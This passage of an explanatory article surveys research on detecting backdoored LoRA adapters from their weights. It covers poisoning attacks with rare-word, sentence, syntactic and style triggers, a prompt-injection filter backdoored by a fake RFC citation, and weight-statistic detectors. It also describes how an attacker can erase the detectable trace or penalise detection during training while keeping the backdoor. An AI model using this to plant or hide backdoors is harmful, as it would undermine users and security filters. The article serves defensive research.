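# Training a small classifier to detect backdoored LoRA adapters without knowing the trigger

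## What is a backdoored adapter, and why look for one without its trigger?

A LoRA adapter is a small file that changes how a large language model behaves without replacing the model. People train adapters to make a general-purpose model better at one job, such as writing code or classifying text, and share them on public repositories like Hugging Face. A backdoored adapter does the job its publisher advertises, but it also contains a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a secret trigger. People who download the adapter don't have the trigger, so researchers have trained small classifiers that take a whole adapter as input and estimate whether it contains a backdoor without knowing or guessing the trigger.

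### How LoRA works

A language model keeps what it has learned in weight matrices, large grids of numbers that multiply the signal passing through each layer. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them, and the result is a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper route, low-rank adaptation. Their method freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains only an update ΔW, which the model adds to it:

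W = W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW = BA

If W₀ has d_out rows and d_in columns, then A has r rows and d_in columns, and B has d_out rows and r columns. A maps the input to r numbers, and B maps those to d_out numbers. The number r, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the update can have and is usually much smaller than d_out and d_in.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models with about 7 billion parameters, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B together hold 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers, or about 0.8% as many. In a more extreme example from Hu and colleagues, adapting only two matrices per layer of GPT-3 at rank 4 shrank the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

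Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so ΔW is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the base model. (In practice the software also multiplies BA by a fixed constant, α/r.) After training, a user can keep the adapter separate or add BA into W₀, which makes the model run as fast as the base model. Keeping the adapter separate also makes it easier to inspect, because multiplying B by A recovers everything that training changed in that matrix, with none of the base model's weights mixed in.

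An adapter normally changes many weight matrices. Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. The attention block has four weight matrices (the query, key, value and output projections), and in most current models the MLP block has three (gate, up and down). Whoever trains the adapter chooses which of the seven to adapt. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, while many later adapters cover all seven.

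### A backdoor in a security filter

A backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen output when its input contains the trigger and its normal output otherwise. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They insert the trigger into some training examples, replace the correct answers with the output they want, and mix the altered examples with the rest. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples they alter. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Researchers count only inputs whose correct answer differs from the attacker's output, since otherwise a correct answer could pass for a successful attack.

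Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, built an example small enough to follow in full. The adapter is a security filter that labels a user's prompt INJECTION or BENIGN. A prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model drop its instructions and follow someone else's. The base model is Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, and the adapter has rank 16 on all seven projections. The clean training set has 546 labelled prompts.

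To poison the training set, Lelle copied k of its injection prompts, put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy, and labelled the copies BENIGN. The phrase looks like a citation of an internet standard. The originals stayed in the set with their correct labels, so the number of correctly labelled examples was the same for every k. Lelle then tested each adapter on 116 other prompts, 60 of them injections, with and without the phrase.

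| Poisoned examples (k) | Attack success with trigger | Accuracy without trigger | Injections caught without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 95.7% | 91.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 94.5% | 91.7% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 96.3% | 95.0% |
| 23 | 91.7% | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 25 | 100% | 95.7% | 91.7% |
| 50 | 100% | 94.8% | 90.0% |

The rows for 15, 20 and 23 are averages over three training runs, and the others are single runs. At k = 10 the backdoor doesn't work. The 1.7% is one prompt in 60, and the clean adapter also let one through. At k = 25 the phrase gets every injection past the filter. Between these values, the result depends heavily on chance. At k = 22 the standard deviation across the three runs was about 22 percentage points, which Lelle attributes to the random selection of injection prompts.

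Adding 25 examples to 546 makes a poisoning rate of 4.4%. (Lelle's headline figure of 4.2% fits 23 examples out of 546.) The exact threshold depends on the set-up. On the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, five poisoned examples gave 58% success. At rank 8 instead of 16, 25 examples gave only about 53%, and a longer trigger made of common English words reached 79% on average at the same count. In all of these variations, a few dozen examples at most were enough to create a backdoor that worked at least half the time.

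The adapters in the rows for k = 0 and k = 25 have the same accuracy and catch the same share of injections, although the first is clean and the second has a backdoor that never failed in testing. A developer who downloaded the second adapter and ran the standard test set would find nothing wrong, because no prompt in that set contains the trigger, and more test data of the same kind would not help.

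The problem is not limited to classifiers. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on school mathematics problems with a 5% poisoning rate. The backdoored adapters complied with 69% to 83% of harmful requests containing a trigger, depending on the attack and the base model. Someone judging these adapters by their arithmetic would have no reason to try such a request.

### Four kinds of trigger

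Lelle's citation is only one possible trigger, and a detector that learns the marks of one kind may miss another. Most research on backdoored adapters uses four attacks from 2019 to 2021, each with a different kind of trigger.

The **RIPPLES** attack, from Kurita, Michel and Neubig's *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), inserts rare, meaningless strings such as "cf", "mn" and "bb" into sentences as triggers. Adding "cf" to one film review raised the model's predicted probability that the review was positive from 0.1% to 100%. The strings are rare because a common word would set off the backdoor by accident and reveal it, and later training on clean text would probably overwrite the backdoor. The original attack also changed the training objective so that the backdoor would survive further fine-tuning, but in work on adapters, "RIPPLES" mostly refers to the trigger words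 alone.

**InsertSent** uses a fixed sentence as its trigger. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) inserted "I watched this 3D movie last weekend" at random points in negative film reviews and relabelled them as positive. With 1% of the training reviews poisoned, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's. A person might not notice the sentence because it reads naturally in a film review.

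The trigger in the **Syntactic** attack is a sentence's grammatical structure, whatever words it contains. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) used a paraphrasing model to rewrite sentences into one unusual structure, written S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.), which means a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. For example, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Against a defence that filters out odd-looking insertions, this attack kept a success rate above 90%, while the attacks that inserted words or sentences fell to about 50%.

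**StyleBkd** uses writing style as the trigger. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021) rewrote training examples in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets. They picked whichever style the target model could most easily distinguish from normal text, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in almost all cases.

Later detectors train on adapters that use these four with small changes. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, inserted one of five rare words or a slightly longer sentence about a 3D film, applied the same grammatical template, or rewrote the text in biblical style, always at a 5% poisoning rate. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still tests against rare words, a fixed phrase and the same template. Attackers can also use other triggers. Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*,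 describe backdoors that respond to a topic, a stated year, or several keys that must all be present.

### Who knows what

The attacker is the person who trains and publishes the adapter. In Lelle's account, the attacker controls the training data and procedure, can test the adapter as often as they like before release, and writes its description. They cannot change the base model, whose published weights anyone can verify, or tamper with the user's software. They do not need to do either if the adapter is used in a filter that reads messages from outsiders, because they can send it a message containing the trigger.

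The defender has the adapter's weights, the base model and the adapter's stated purpose, but not the training data, the trigger or the output the attacker wants. Sun and colleagues assume instead that the defender does not know the task. Obidov and Guo allow the defender a small set of ordinary prompts known to be clean.

Lelle's threat model allows the attacker to alter the training procedure in any way, but the adapters in the experiments come from ordinary training on poisoned data. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* that their attacker does not adapt to the detector. Both sets of results therefore show only how well a detector catches attackers who are not trying to evade it.

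### Searching for the trigger, or classifying the adapter

A defender can look for the trigger by trying many inputs, or constructing them with optimisation, until one makes the model misbehave. If this works, it proves there is a backdoor and shows what it does, but the search space is huge. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads), there are 10⁴⁰ possible sequences of eight tokens. The defender may not need the exact phrase, since Lelle's backdoor also responded to other RFC numbers, but does need to get close. The defender also has to recognise the attacker's output without knowing in advance what it is. If the trigger is a grammatical structure or a biblical style, there is no single string to find.

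Sun and colleagues compared older detectors with their own, PEFTGuard, which classifies adapters from their weights. The test adapters did sentiment analysis on a small language model, RoBERTa, with a fixed sentence as the trigger. T-Miner, which generates candidate triggers, was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. PICCOLO, which uses optimisation to estimate which words belong to a trigger, reached 76%, and PEFTGuard reached 99%. The comparison somewhat favours PEFTGuard, because it had trained on adapters poisoned in the same way as the test adapters, which a trigger search does not do, and because T-Miner was designed for an older type of network. However, neither search method could run on adapters that produce free text instead of a label.

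The time required is another reason not to search for triggers. Lelle puts the number of adapters on public repositories in the hundreds of thousands, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argue that running a model on test inputs for each one is too slow to screen that many.

Classifying the whole adapter avoids searching for its trigger. The defender trains many adapters, some clean and some poisoned, and fits a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier can then score a new adapter without needing its trigger. This relies on different backdoors leaving similar traces, for instance in the statistics of the weights. The classifier can miss a new backdoor that leaves a different trace.

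A score also doesn't show what the backdoor does or which inputs trigger it. Obidov and Guo object that a flagged adapter must then be discarded or repaired separately, so every false alarm wastes a clean adapter or the effort of repairing it. Their own system instead checks each prompt as it arrives, and it rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts in their tests. This protects someone who has already decided to run the adapter, but it doesn't help a repository decide which adapters to host.

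### Measuring a detector

The results often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned adapter above a randomly chosen clean one. For example, if a detector scores four clean adapters at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three poisoned ones at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, there are 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of one poisoned and one clean adapter. The poisoned adapter scores higher in every pair except 0.5 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

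Acting on the scores requires a threshold. Flagging everything above 0.4 catches all three poisoned adapters but also flags one of the four clean ones, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces the false positive rate to zero but misses the poisoned adapter that scored 0.5. The AUROC is 0.92 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

For this reason, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, prefer AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate the two groups without depending on a threshold. When they report accuracy, they set the threshold using the true number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which a real defender would not know. A high AUROC therefore does not guarantee that anyone can find a good threshold in advance. The number of clean adapters also limits how precisely a test can measure the false positive rate. With four,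 as in this example and in Lelle's main test of detectors, the measured rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so a detector that scores 0% could still raise many false alarms in practice.

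## What trace does a backdoor leave in an adapter's weights?

A detector can recognise a poisoned adapter from its weights only if learning a backdoor changes the weights differently from learning an ordinary task. In 2021, researchers found such a difference in image classifiers and explained where it came from. Several statistics also separate clean from poisoned LoRA adapters, but the statistics that do so vary between experiments, and something other than the backdoor may cause part of the separation.

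### Earlier signatures in image and code models

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh et al., 2021) examines only the last layer of image classifiers for signs of a backdoor, or "trojan". This layer is a matrix with one row per class. The network multiplies each row by the image's features, the numbers computed by the earlier layers, and picks the class with the highest result. Each training step adds a multiple of the image's features to the row for the image's label and subtracts multiples of them from the other rows. Suppose an attacker puts a trigger on images of every class and labels them all "stop sign". The "stop sign" row then accumulates features from all the classes, while every other row accumulates features only from its own. Because the features in these networks are never negative, the average weight in the "stop sign" row should be unusually high.

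Fields and colleagues averaged each row and computed

Q = (highest average − second-highest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

A Q near 1 means one row has a much higher value than the rest. The tests covered 174 backdoored and 502 clean classifiers from TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoor detection. When the trigger was a small coloured polygon, a Q threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Triggers that applied an Instagram filter to the whole image were harder to detect. At a 9% false positive rate, the paper's text reports that 2% of these models were missed, but its table reports 16%.

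Poisoning also adds examples to the target class, and a large class might produce a high row without any backdoor. To check, Fields and colleagues trained models on German traffic signs, where the smallest class has 210 images and the largest 2,250. The target row stood out whether they attacked the smallest class or the largest.

The signature did not appear in language models of code. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2024) planted backdoors in nine models that classify source code. In one task, adding a line of code with no effect on the program made the models label different programs as copies of each other at least 97% of the time. Yet the weights for the target class showed no shift relative to those for the other class. There was still no visible shift when only the classifier layer was trained, which should have forced the backdoor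 into that layer.

Hussain and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the change over more weights, and that triggers in code are subtler than image filters. The original explanation also depends on features never being negative, which transformers do not guarantee. An adapter that generates free text has no row per class to compare, so research on adapters examines the update ΔW.

### Singular values and the statistics built on them

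The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each piece takes the component of the layer's input along one direction v, multiplies it by the singular value σ, and adds the result to the layer's output along one direction u. Both u and v have length 1, so σ is the strength of the piece. The u vectors of different pieces are perpendicular to each other, and so are the v vectors. The largest singular value is σ₁. A rank-16 update has at most 16 singular values above zero, and the full list is called its spectrum.

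The spectrum of the weight update reveals a backdoor much more reliably than the spectrum of the complete weights. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method that uses the strongest singular directions to flag triggered prompts. With weight differences, it worked perfectly on all five backdoored models tested. With the complete weights, it worked perfectly on two, but on another it flagged only 6.7% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 9.7% of ordinary ones. A LoRA adapter file contains only the weight difference, so there is no need to subtract the base model's weights.

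The table below defines the main statistics and applies them to two invented rank-4 updates, one with singular values (2, 2, 2, 2) and one with (3.5, 1, 1, 1). In the formulas, pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσ is each singular value's share of the total, and the logarithm is natural.

| Statistic | Formula | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (3.5, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 2.00 | 3.50 |
| Frobenius norm | √(Σσᵢ²) | 4.00 | 3.91 |
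| Concentration | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Entropy, H | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ | 1.39 | 1.20 |
| Effective rank | exp(H) | 4.00 | 3.31 |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 4.00 | 1.24 |

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW, measures the overall size of the update. The two updates are almost the same size but differ in shape. The first uses four directions equally, while a single direction accounts for over half of the second. Concentration, entropy and the two ranks measure only shape, so multiplying ΔW by a constant doesn't change them. Effective rank and stable rank both estimate how many directions matter, but stable rank squares the singular values, so it falls much faster when one of them dominates.

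Kurtosis is high when a few values in a set lie much farther from the mean than the rest. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance. Many authors subtract 3, the value for a normal distribution, and call the result excess kurtosis. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute kurtosis over all the entries of ΔW, while Pitzalis and colleagues compute it over the singular values of ΔW.

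The kurtosis of ΔW's entries and the kurtosis of its singular values can be unrelated. Suppose ΔW is a rank-one update, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. If u₁ and v₁ each have only one non-zero entry, ΔW also has only one, and the kurtosis of its entries is very high. If each vector instead has entries of equal magnitude and mixed signs, the entries of ΔW also have equal magnitude, and their kurtosis is very low. The singular values are identical in both cases. Kurtosis over singular values also depends on how many there are. One large value above a set of equal ones gives an excess kurtosis of −0.67 among four values and about 11 among sixteen, however large it is.

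### Getting the singular values without building ΔW

A full-sized update has millions of entries, and decomposing hundreds of such matrices per adapter would be slow. The low rank allows a shortcut based on QR factorisation, which splits a tall matrix into a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and a small square matrix R. Both groups apply it to the two LoRA matrices:

B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A

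ΔW = BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

Multiplying by Q_B or Q_Aᵀ turns vectors without stretching them, so the non-zero singular values of ΔW are those of the small matrix R_B R_Aᵀ. At rank 16, this matrix has 16 × 16 = 256 entries. At rank 1, R_B and R_A are the lengths of the two vectors (up to sign), and the product of these lengths is the only non-zero singular value.

The same shortcut works on parts of an update. Each of an attention block's parallel heads corresponds to a slice of the rows of B. Pitzalis and colleagues factorise each slice separately, so that averaging over all the heads does not hide a change in one. They also analyse the sum of the query and value updates by placing the two B matrices side by side and stacking the two A matrices. The shortcut does not work for kurtosis over matrix entries, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reconstruct ΔW to compute it.

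### Why a backdoor might dominate a few directions

A backdoor is usually a simple rule that produces a particular output when the trigger appears. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues argue that such a rule can dominate the update, giving a poisoned adapter higher concentration and lower entropy than a clean one. Pitzalis and colleagues add that a backdoor has to override what the model would otherwise do, which the model often learns from a few influential examples, while training on an ordinary task mostly extends existing behaviour.

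The argument is plausible, but the work cited for it addresses another problem. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, start from a base model that already has a backdoor and ask why training a LoRA adapter on clean data does not remove it. For a simplified linear classifier, they prove that the clean update suppresses the backdoor once its scaling factor exceeds

s* = (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

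Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the base weights and of the update. The number ρ_bd measures how strongly the trigger pushes towards the attacker's label, and ρ_eff measures how much more the update strengthens the correct label than it responds to the trigger. In the BERT and RoBERTa models that Luong and Chen measured, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre, which makes the threshold hard to reach. This explains why a backdoor survives in a base model, but it does not show that a backdoor dominates the update of an adapter trained to contain one.

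One objection is that many ordinary tasks are simple too, so a clean adapter that only has to answer INJECTION or BENIGN might also need very few directions.

### Shape or size?

One way to test the hypothesis is to use each statistic alone as a detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did this for each base model with 400 clean adapters, trained on eight datasets, and 100 poisoned ones. The triggers were "cf" and "Important update:", at poisoning rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. They computed an AUROC for each of the four attention projections at layer 21 and averaged the four:

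| Statistic | Qwen 2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.639 | 0.651 | 0.619 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.606 | 0.597 | 0.570 |
| Concentration | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Entropy | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
| Kurtosis of entries | 0.831 | 0.979 | 0.786 |

The two measures of size do little better than chance, and the three measures of shape do much better. But these results support the hypothesis less directly than they seem to. Any AUROC below 0.5 was replaced with 1 minus its value, because the direction of the difference can change between models. A high AUROC therefore shows that poisoned and clean adapters differ, but not that the poisoned ones are more concentrated. In addition, the highest AUROC, 0.979, is for the kurtosis of the entries, which can be high or low for the same spectrum.

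Lelle obtained nearly the opposite result with the prompt-injection filters on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Each adapter changes 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers. Lelle compared 4 clean adapters with 30 poisoned ones, each trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples, and summarised each adapter with 19 numbers. The best of these, with an AUROC of 1.000, was the standard deviation of the Frobenius norms of the 196 updates, after dividing each norm by √(d_in × d_out) to make matrices of different sizes comparable. The average norm of the MLP updates reached 0.992 and the average over all updates 0.983, while most measures of concentration scored between 0.52 and 0.64.

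The average entropy of the MLP updates scored 0.917 and was lower in the poisoned adapters, as expected if a backdoor creates a dominant direction. Lelle's conclusion that the results decisively rule out such a direction is therefore too strong.

The result for norms is unlikely to be luck. If poisoning had no effect, the four clean adapters would have the four lowest values in only one of about 46,000 random orderings. But the gap between the groups is small. The clean values run from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of 10⁻⁴) and the poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119, which leaves a gap of about 1% of the values themselves and about a third of the clean group's range. A fifth clean adapter trained with slightly different settings could easily land among the poisoned ones, and the separation largely disappeared on the 7B version of Qwen.

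### Why the two results might differ

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured only attention, while Lelle measured both attention and MLP projections. In Lelle's adapters, the average norm was 1.9% to 2.9% higher in the poisoned group for the three MLP projections, but only 0.4% to 1.4% higher for the four attention projections. Lelle also averaged the shape statistics over many matrices, which would hide a strong concentration in just a few of them.

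The size of the adapters may also matter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues applied LoRA at layer 21, and their appendix refers to "non-finetuned layers", which suggests that each adapter changed only that layer. The task and the backdoor would then have had to share 16 directions in each of four matrices, whereas in Lelle's adapters they could spread over 196 matrices. Choosing a late layer also helped. In a sweep over layers, a combined score for how well clean and poisoned adapters separate was 0.27 at layer 3 and 0.07 at layer 9, but 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. Raising the rank at layer 21 from 8 to 32 moved the score only from 0.61 to 0.75.

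The variety of clean tasks best explains the disagreement about norms. All of Lelle's adapters learned the same task from the same clean examples in 200 training steps, so the clean ones had almost identical norms and a shift of 1% or 2% was visible. In a bank that mixes arithmetic, coding and film reviews, the norm depends heavily on the task, so a shift that small would not be visible.

Pitzalis and colleagues provide some support for this. Their adapters vary in dataset, rank and LoRA variant, and their detector relies mostly on shape. They used SHAP, which divides a prediction into one contribution per feature. Their detector is a logistic regression, so a feature's contribution depends on its coefficient and on how far its value is from the average. Concentration, kurtosis, entropy and the two ranks accounted for most of the total, while norms and individual singular values generally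 contributed less. Which features contributed most depended on the attack. RIPPLES adapters stood out in concentration and kurtosis, while stable rank distinguished backdoored adapters trained with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training.

How much each feature contributes is partly arbitrary, because effective rank is a function of entropy and a regression can split weight between such related features in many ways. Pitzalis and colleagues also warn against interpreting these contributions as causes.

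The output the attacker chose might explain why Lelle found so little concentration in the spectrum. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues give "HACKED" as an example of what a backdoor might print. No ordinary task needs that word, so the update has to create a new output direction for it. Lelle's backdoor answers BENIGN, which the clean adapter must also be able to write, so it could reuse an existing direction and leave the shape of the spectrum almost unchanged. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

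Finally, Lelle's statistic may not measure the backdoor at all. The poisoned training sets contain extra examples, and some prompts in them appear twice with opposite labels. Fitting these contradictions could enlarge some of the updates even if no backdoor results. Lelle's own numbers point this way:

| Poisoned examples (k) | Attack success | Spread of norms (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (highest of four) | about 2% or less | 1.052 |
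| 3 | 0% | 1.060 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.101 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 1.113 |
| 15 (average) | 31.1% | 1.079 |
| 20 (average) | 72.8% | 1.085 |

The adapters with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples have no working backdoor, yet all three have higher values than every clean adapter, and the one with 10 is also higher than the average at 15 or 20. Each is a single training run, so the order among them means little, but a rule that flags everything above the clean adapters would flag all three. A repository might want to know about failed poisoning attempts, but a statistic that reacts to them does not measure whether a backdoor is present.

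Control adapters, trained on the same number of extra examples with the phrase in front but with correct labels, would help to settle this. Lelle describes none. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a control for each backdoored model on the same prompts, trigger included, with normal answers. Two of their results had looked like successful detections until they ran the same analysis on the controls. In one, the backdoored model's weights pointed to the trigger word, but the control's weights pointed to it just as strongly. Any model trained on many examples containing an unusual phrase may learn to recognise it, whether or not the phrase triggers a different behaviour.

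### What the trace corresponds to inside the model

In some adapters, the strongest singular direction promotes tokens related to the attacker's output. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the top direction of the output projection at layer 21 of Llama 3.2 3B and listed the 20 vocabulary tokens it promotes most. They recorded the position of the first token related to "HACK", or 21 if none appeared. Clean adapters averaged 21.0. Poisoned ones averaged 20.35 at a 1% poisoning rate, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%. Strong poisoning therefore puts a related token near the top of the list, but at 1% the list almost always lacks one.

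Reading a direction from the middle of a model as if it were final output ignores what the later layers do to it. Petrowitsch and colleagues corrected for this with a matrix that estimates the average effect of those layers. With the correction, a word naming the backdoor's behaviour ranked among the top ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings, all based on Qwen3.5-4B. However, they already knew which word to look for, while a defender would have to notice it among the other tokens.

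Finding a readable word in the weights doesn't prove that those weights make the backdoor work. Lelle tested this with activation patching, which replaces part of one model's internal computation with the same part from another. The test used one clean adapter, one adapter poisoned with 25 examples, and 30 injection prompts containing the trigger. Lelle ran the clean adapter on the prompts and saved the outputs of one type of projection in four neighbouring layers. He then ran the poisoned adapter on the same prompts, replacing its outputs at those points with the saved ones. If the backdoor depends on that projection in those layers, the attack should fail.

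Without patching, the attack succeeded on 73.3% of the prompts. Lelle then tried all 25 possible groups of four layers for three types of projection:

| Projection patched | Lowest attack success | Average over all groups | Groups below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value (attention) | 46.7% | 60.5% | 0 of 25 |
| Gate (MLP) | 10.0% | 37.1% | 6 of 25 |
| Down (MLP) | 3.3% | 27.6% | 13 of 25 |

Replacing the down projection's output in layers 18 to 21 reduced the number of prompts on which the attack succeeded from 22 of 30 to one. This is strong evidence that the backdoor in this adapter runs through the MLP blocks in the middle and later layers. The evidence comes from a single pair of adapters, and Lelle did not patch the up projection or the other three attention projections.

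Poisoning changed the gate projection most, increasing its norm by 2.9%, but patching the down projection, whose norm rose by only 1.9%, weakened the attack more. The value projection mattered least in Lelle's test, yet it contributed most to the detector that Pitzalis and colleagues trained. Their adapters had only query and value updates, so the detector could not use MLP updates.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found an even clearer separation between the trace and the mechanism. Khilar fine-tuned small models without LoRA, then tried to recover their triggers by measuring how strongly the weight changes in early layers act on each token of the vocabulary. The raw scores were nearly useless because fine-tuning tends to strengthen the same directions of a base model whatever the task. Even for two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation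 of 0.78. When Khilar instead compared each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token out of 49,152 was "ledger".

Then Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. So although the trace reliably indicated a backdoor in these models, an attacker can remove it and keep the backdoor. When Khilar added the detection score to the training objective as a penalty, the method no longer found the trigger and the attack still succeeded every time.

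## How is a small detector built from those statistics?

Lelle's prompt-injection filters were so alike that one statistic and a cut-off could separate the clean ones from the poisoned. In a bank that mixes tasks, no single statistic does this reliably, so a detector reduces each adapter to a list of numbers (its features) and feeds them to a trained classifier. The three main designs differ mostly in how many features they keep per adapter: 20, 49,152 or just over a billion.

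### Twenty numbers from one layer

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) described the smallest of these detectors in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, and later work calls it WSD. Their revised version takes the A and B matrices of the four attention projections at layer 21 and computes five statistics for each update, giving 20 numbers in total: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, concentration, entropy and the kurtosis of the entries.

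These numbers have very different ranges. Concentration cannot exceed 1, for example, while kurtosis can be far larger. The detector therefore standardises each number x by subtracting its mean μ over a reference set of adapters and dividing by its standard deviation s:

z = (x − μ) / s

If kurtosis averages 2.1 with a standard deviation of 1.2, an adapter with a kurtosis of 5.4 gets z = 2.75. Logistic regression then turns the 20 standardised values into a score between 0 and 1:

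score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₀z₂₀ + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the poisoned adapters in the bank score close to 1 and the clean ones close to 0.

A weighted sum can separate adapters that no single statistic separates. Suppose three clean adapters have standardised concentrations of −1, 0 and 1, and kurtoses of −1, 0 and 1 respectively. Three poisoned adapters have the same concentrations but kurtoses of 0, 1 and 2. Concentration alone gives an AUROC of 0.5, and kurtosis alone gives 0.78. But kurtosis minus concentration separates the two groups perfectly, because it is 0 for every clean adapter and 1 for every poisoned one. Concentration helps only because it indicates how much kurtosis to expect from a clean adapter with the same concentration.

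The threshold τ comes from a validation set of adapters that played no part in fitting the weights. If every poisoned adapter in it scores above every clean one, the rule is

τ = highest clean score + 0.25 × (lowest poisoned score − highest clean score)

If the highest clean score is 0.2 and the lowest poisoned score is 0.8, τ is 0.35, which is closer to the clean group. If the two groups overlap, τ is instead the threshold with the highest Youden's J, which is the share of poisoned adapters caught minus the share of clean adapters wrongly flagged.

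Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, and all three classified every held-out adapter correctly. None of the five statistics, averaged over the four projections, had done this well alone, so combining them seems to have helped.

The original version added the four updates together before computing the five statistics, so each adapter became five numbers. Adding the updates can hide a pattern in one projection among unrelated changes in the other three. It also requires the four matrices to have the same shape, which they do not in many current models. On Llama 3.2 3B, this version correctly classified 49 of 50 clean test adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones, an accuracy of 97%. Kurtosis and concentration together received just over 80% of the total weight.

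Only the five-number version has been tested independently, and it performed poorly. Pitzalis and colleagues ran it on Llama 2 7B adapters that change the query and value projections in all 32 layers. Even when they trained and tested it on the same attack, its AUROC was 0.45 for RIPPLES, 0.41 for Syntactic and 0.64 for StyleBkd. The most likely reason is that the detector examines only one of those layers, whereas the adapters in the original experiments apparently changed only layer 21. The 20-number version might do better, but it would have only ten numbers here because these adapters don't update the key or output projections.

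### Sixteen numbers for every attention head

Z-PEFT, the detector that Pitzalis and colleagues built, keeps much more detail. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and each head corresponds to 128 of the 4,096 rows in a query or value update. Z-PEFT computes 16 numbers for each of these slices: the eight largest singular values, the sum of all singular values, the Frobenius norm and its square, stable rank, entropy, effective rank, concentration and the kurtosis of the singular values. It does this for three blocks, which are the query update, the value update and the sum of the two:

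32 layers × 32 heads × 3 blocks × 16 statistics = 49,152 features

The standardised features go into a logistic regression like WSD's. They are always in the same order, so feature 5,000, for example, is the same statistic of the same head in every adapter.

With this many features, fitting the training data is not evidence that the detector works. In one experiment, labeling all 850 training adapters correctly meant satisfying 850 conditions with 49,153 adjustable numbers, which is almost always possible, even if the labels are random. Plain logistic regression also has no finite best set of weights here, because once the weights separate the two groups, scaling them all up always improves the fit slightly.

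Regularisation solves both problems by penalising large weights. In its standard form, training minimises

½ Σ wⱼ² + C × Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·zᵢ + b)))

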